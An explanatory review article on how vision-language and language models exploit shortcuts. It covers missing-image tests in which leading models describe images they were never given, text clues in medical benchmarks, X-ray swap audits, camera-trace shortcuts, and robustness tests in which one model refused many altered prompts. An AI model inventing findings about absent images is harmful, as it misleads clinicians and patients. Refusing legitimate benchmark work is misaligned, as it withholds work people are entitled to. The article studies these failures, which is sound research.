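In a missing-input test, researchers ask a question about an image, such as what kind of fracture an X-ray shows, without attaching the image. A model that relies on the image should respond that the image is missing. If a model answers correctly anyway, it must have gotten the answer from the text or from memory.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 such questions. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, claimed to read a Texas number plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described missing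 images 90% to 100% of the time.

The researchers also tested four models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average, and they kept the most on medical benchmarks. The table gives accuracy without the images, then with them, for the three models and three benchmarks where the published counts allow a direct comparison.

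| | MicroVQA (microscope images) | MedXpertQA-MM (medical cases) | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% / 61.5% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 47.9% / 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% / 63.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 49.6% / 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% / 68.8% | 37.9% / 77.8% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

Guessing would score 20% on a question with five options and 25% on one with four, so all three models did much better than chance without the images. But the images also helped all of them. Asadi and colleagues state that every model's score without the images was larger than the gain from adding them. By these counts, that isn't true of Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, where it scored 32.1% without the images and 36.7 points more with them.

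### Faults of the benchmark

A model may score well without images only because the questions contain clues to their answers. To test this, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the benchmark, it scored higher than the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it did this using only text, a high score on ReXVQA is not evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

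In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such hints in 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks by giving 13 versions of open models different parts of each question.

| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and answer options | 62.6% |
| Question and answer options | 54.0% |
| Image and answer options | 43.8% |
| Answer options only | 29.7% |

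Some success without the image is legitimate, because a doctor can often make a good guess from a patient's age and symptoms. But in some questions the wording of the options also gave a superficial clue, because the right answer was noticeably longer or more specific than the wrong ones. When the researchers removed this difference without changing the correct answer, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. It fell by 3.5 points when they removed words such as "always" and "never" that made wrong options look implausible.

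After the length edits, models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. The extra errors went to the edited options, as expected if the models had been using length as a cue. A general increase in difficulty would not by itself explain this pattern.

Removing the compromised questions is difficult because models can also guess correctly by chance. Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed 74% to 77% of each benchmark. Many of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that five models guessing at random would flag about 70%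 of their multiple-choice questions.

Wang and colleagues filtered and repaired questions to produce a set of 1,000 on which accuracy without the image was only 5.2%. This is well below chance, which suggests that the selection favoured questions the models happened to get wrong. Accuracy with the image, question and options was still only 26.6%. That figure is also an imperfect measure of the models' vision, because the researchers blamed 29 of 70 sampled errors on faults in the questions or data.

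### Faults of the model

Accuracy alone can mislead when an image is missing, because a model that answers as though it had seen the image is at fault even if the answer is right. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on 175 questions from a medical journal that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 scored 66% with the pictures. Without them, the models generally still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the pictures because it often declined to answer, which was the right thing to do.

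How often models invent an image depends on the test. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini made up a diagnosis in 18% of cases, compared with 60% in Asadi and colleagues' test. Asadi and colleagues also found that models noticed the missing image more often in chat applications than through programming interfaces. This difference disappeared when the question mentioned an attachment.

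Ahmed and colleagues trace this behaviour to the training loss. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The best model that ignores the image has an average loss of H(*A* | *Q*), the uncertainty about the answer given only the question. The best model that uses both has a loss of H(*A* | *Q*, *V*). Training therefore rewards use of the image only by the difference:

H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = I(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

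Learning to read the image can lower a model's loss only by the amount of information the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the answer to a type of question is "yes" 95% of the time and the image always settles it. A model that ignores the image can reach a loss of 0.20, so learning to read the image can lower the loss by at most 0.20. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, it could lower the loss by 0.69. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises a model for answering without the right image.

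Their experiments support this explanation. They showed models a black image, or a real image unrelated to the question, and counted how often the model answered as if the image were the right one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, did so 45% of the time. Further training on ordinary questions with matching images raised this to 96%. Training that also included black and wrong images, with a refusal as the correct response, lowered it to 6%.

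The repair also made the model decline to answer 22% of questions with the right image, up from 2%. The automated judge tended to overcount invented answers, so their true rates are probably lower. The large differences between the training methods are better evidence than any single rate.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

A missing image is unusual, and a model may still use images well when it has them. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) therefore swapped images instead of removing them in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They asked eight open systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a finding was present, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. One swap left the correct answer unchanged, and the other reversed it.

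A perfect reader would never change a correct answer in the first case and would always change it in the second. The table shows how often six of the systems changed their correct answers. The number before "B" in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of weights.

| System | Changed when the correct answer stayed the same | Changed when it was reversed | Accuracy on all questions |
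|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% | 65% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24% | 54% | 58% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% | 47% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 0% | 0% | 55% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral's answers changed about equally often in both swaps, so they did not depend on the finding. The first three systems did use the image, because their answers changed about twice as often when the finding changed as when it did not. But when a swap made their correct answers wrong, they still gave the same answers roughly half the time. In those cases they may have ignored the image, or they may have used it and failed to detect the finding.

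The audit also shows how a benchmark can hide these differences. In one group of 452 questions, every finding was present, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The text-only model scored 91.8% on these questions, higher than any of the three systems that used the image. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

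A logistic regression on features from an image-only network did better than the vision-language models on questions about whether a finding was present. The average of its accuracies on present and absent findings was 68.5%, compared with 62.3% for Qwen3-VL. Features extracted from an X-ray can therefore contain information that a vision-language model does not turn into correct answers.

### The effect of size

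Larger models of the same family seem to rely on images more. In Ahmed and colleagues' test with black and wrong images, Qwen2.5-VL's rate of unsupported answers fell from 45% with 7 billion weights to 39% with 32 billion and 28% with 72 billion. The largest version still answered more than a quarter of the questions as though it had the right image.

Across model families, size is a poor guide to whether a model uses the image. The largest model Lotfinia and colleagues compared, Mistral-Small-4, gave answers that hardly depended on the X-ray, while the much smaller MedGemma-1.5-4B, which was designed for medicine, did use it. These models also differ in training data and methods.

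*IMCBench* (2026) tested commercial models on conversations in which a patient asks about a skin problem. Removing the photograph lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score for handling uncertainty by 0.19 points on a scale from 1 to 5, but lowered the scores of Nova 2 Lite and Llama 4 Maverick by only 0.01. This fits the view that stronger models get more from images. However, the patient still described the skin problem in words, so the test measures only what the photograph adds to that description.

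### Adding a disease to the X-ray

Edited images can show which part of an image affects a model, not just whether the image matters. Cooke and colleagues used their editor, RoentMod, to show that chest X-ray models raise their scores for diseases that nobody has added. The editor works in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses a real X-ray into a smaller grid of numbers.
2. The program adds random noise to this grid, which hides some of the original but leaves its main outlines.
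3. A network that has learned from X-rays and radiologists' reports removes the noise step by step, guided by a short text such as "right upper lobe mass".
4. A decoder turns the result back into an X-ray.

More noise allows a larger change but preserves less of the patient's anatomy. When the researchers mixed edited X-rays with real ones, radiologists judged 97% of 504 edited images realistic. The editor was less reliable for emphysema and small lung nodules, which appeared in only 76% and 70% of the images meant to show them. The researchers therefore left both conditions out of the later tests.

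The results give little reason to expect that broader data alone will remove the problem. Cooke and colleagues compared two networks from the same software library, one trained only on NIH images and the other on several collections. The one trained on several collections reacted more strongly to unrelated diseases. Adding a lung mass, an enlarged heart, or fluid in or around the lungs substantially changed its scores for every disease tested.

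Saliency maps also suggested that the NIH network relied on a shortcut. When the network changed its score for an absent disease, the maps highlighted the added disease instead of the area where the absent one would normally appear.

Retraining on edited images reduced this reliance, but it helped more with some diseases than others. The table gives the AUC on PadChest, a Spanish collection that was not used to train either of the networks trained on NIH images. Of the large pretrained models, Ark+ relied least on unrelated diseases.

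| Finding | NIH images only | NIH and edited images | Ark+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pneumonia | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Hernia | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Lung mass | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

The gain was large for hernia but tiny for pneumonia, so reliance on other diseases was probably not the main reason the NIH network recognised pneumonia badly in Spain. Ark+ did much better on pneumonia, which suggests that broad training can improve recognition of the disease even when some shortcuts remain. However, Cooke and colleagues group Ark+ with models trained on all the collections, so PadChest may not have been an external test for it.

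### Traces of the camera

Large image collections contain cues that would remain after someone edited the visible content of the images. Cameras and image-processing software leave faint patterns in the pixels, and photographers use different equipment for different subjects. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that football photographs in a web collection tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. A network learning to match pictures with captions could therefore use traces of the lens as weak evidence that a picture shows football.

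The researchers fitted linear probes to the representations of pretrained image encoders. The probes predicted, with accuracy well above chance, how an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized, and properties such as camera make and exposure time. Pathology models similarly encode which medical centre supplied a slide.

To test whether such traces affect recognition, they classified each image by finding the most similar images in a labelled collection. In one version of the test, only images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image. In the other, images of the wrong classes shared its compression. Accuracy was lower in the second version, so compression influenced which images the encoder represented as similar.

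More training data did not remove this effect. Networks trained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet were more sensitive to compression than those trained on the 1,000-class version, in which compression and class are less strongly linked. The networks' training methods also differed somewhat, so Stojnić and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which they recompressed the 1,000-class images and varied how often the compression matched the class.

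As the link between compression and class in the training images became stronger, a ResNet-50 encoded compression more clearly and was more easily misled by it. Probes also became better at detecting resizing and camera make, although the researchers had planted only a compression cue. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell noticeably only when the link was strong. When the test images had the same link as the training images, accuracy rose instead, as it does when an internal test contains the training data's cue.

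Randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting some to greyscale during training made the network much less sensitive to both processing and camera traces. DINOv2, whose developers used these methods, is among the least sensitive large encoders. The traces can also be useful, since they partly explain why some encoders are good at telling AI-generated pictures from photographs.

### Surface cues in text

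Language models have long had similar problems. In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) reviewed models such as BERT, which were small by current standards. One standard task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in the training data often contained words such as "no" and "never", so models learned to answer "contradiction" when such a word appeared.

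Suppose the first sentence is "The shop was empty all morning" and the second is "No customers were in the shop at ten o'clock." The second follows from the first, but a model that relies on the word "no" will call it a contradiction. The model will still do well on an internal test if most sentences with "no" in that test are contradictions. The review reports that larger versions of the same model generalised better to data without such patterns, which agrees with the results for Qwen2.5-VL.

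Later tests added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems. A problem might say that a shop sold 12 apples in the morning and 8 in the afternoon, and that 3 of them were bruised, then ask how many it sold. A model that subtracts the 3 is treating every number as part of the calculation. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites a 2024 study, GSM-Symbolic, in which adding one clause that merely seemed relevant reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

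More recent models cope much better with altered text. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the order of the words or alternated the words of two problems. Each prompt explained how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered prompts, so its lower score does not show that it could not do the mathematics. The average accuracy of some open models fell by up to 54%.

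The open models' failures do not necessarily reveal shortcuts, because a model can understand the mathematics and still fail at the extra task of restoring scrambled text. The successes are also limited evidence of understanding. The original problems and their answers were public, and the changes left the answers the same, so a model could restore the text, recognise the problem and recall its answer. But the stronger models clearly did not depend on the exact form of the text.

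### Proofs checked by computer

New mathematical proofs are much stronger evidence that AI systems can do more than exploit surface cues. In 2026, AI systems solved open problems, which had no published answer to recall. Many of the proofs were in a form that a computer can check with a program such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules.

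A network can pass a test of cows and camels by using accidental cues that the test set shares with the training data. This kind of shortcut cannot explain a model's success at writing proofs that pass a proof checker, because the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, however closely it resembles correct proofs. The model may have found the idea for a proof by noticing a superficial resemblance to another problem, but this does not make the proof less correct.

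A model's success in mathematics does not show that it reads X-rays properly. The text of a mathematical problem contains everything needed to solve it, but the evidence for pneumonia is in the image, and the model has to extract it before reasoning can help. No program can check a diagnosis against the patient's lungs the way Lean checks a proof. The model's own explanation is a poor substitute for such a check, since the models that Asadi and colleagues tested wrote detailed and plausible findings for X-rays they had never received. Better reasoning can make the problem harder to notice. When those models had more time to reason, their benchmark scores rose whether or not they were given the images.
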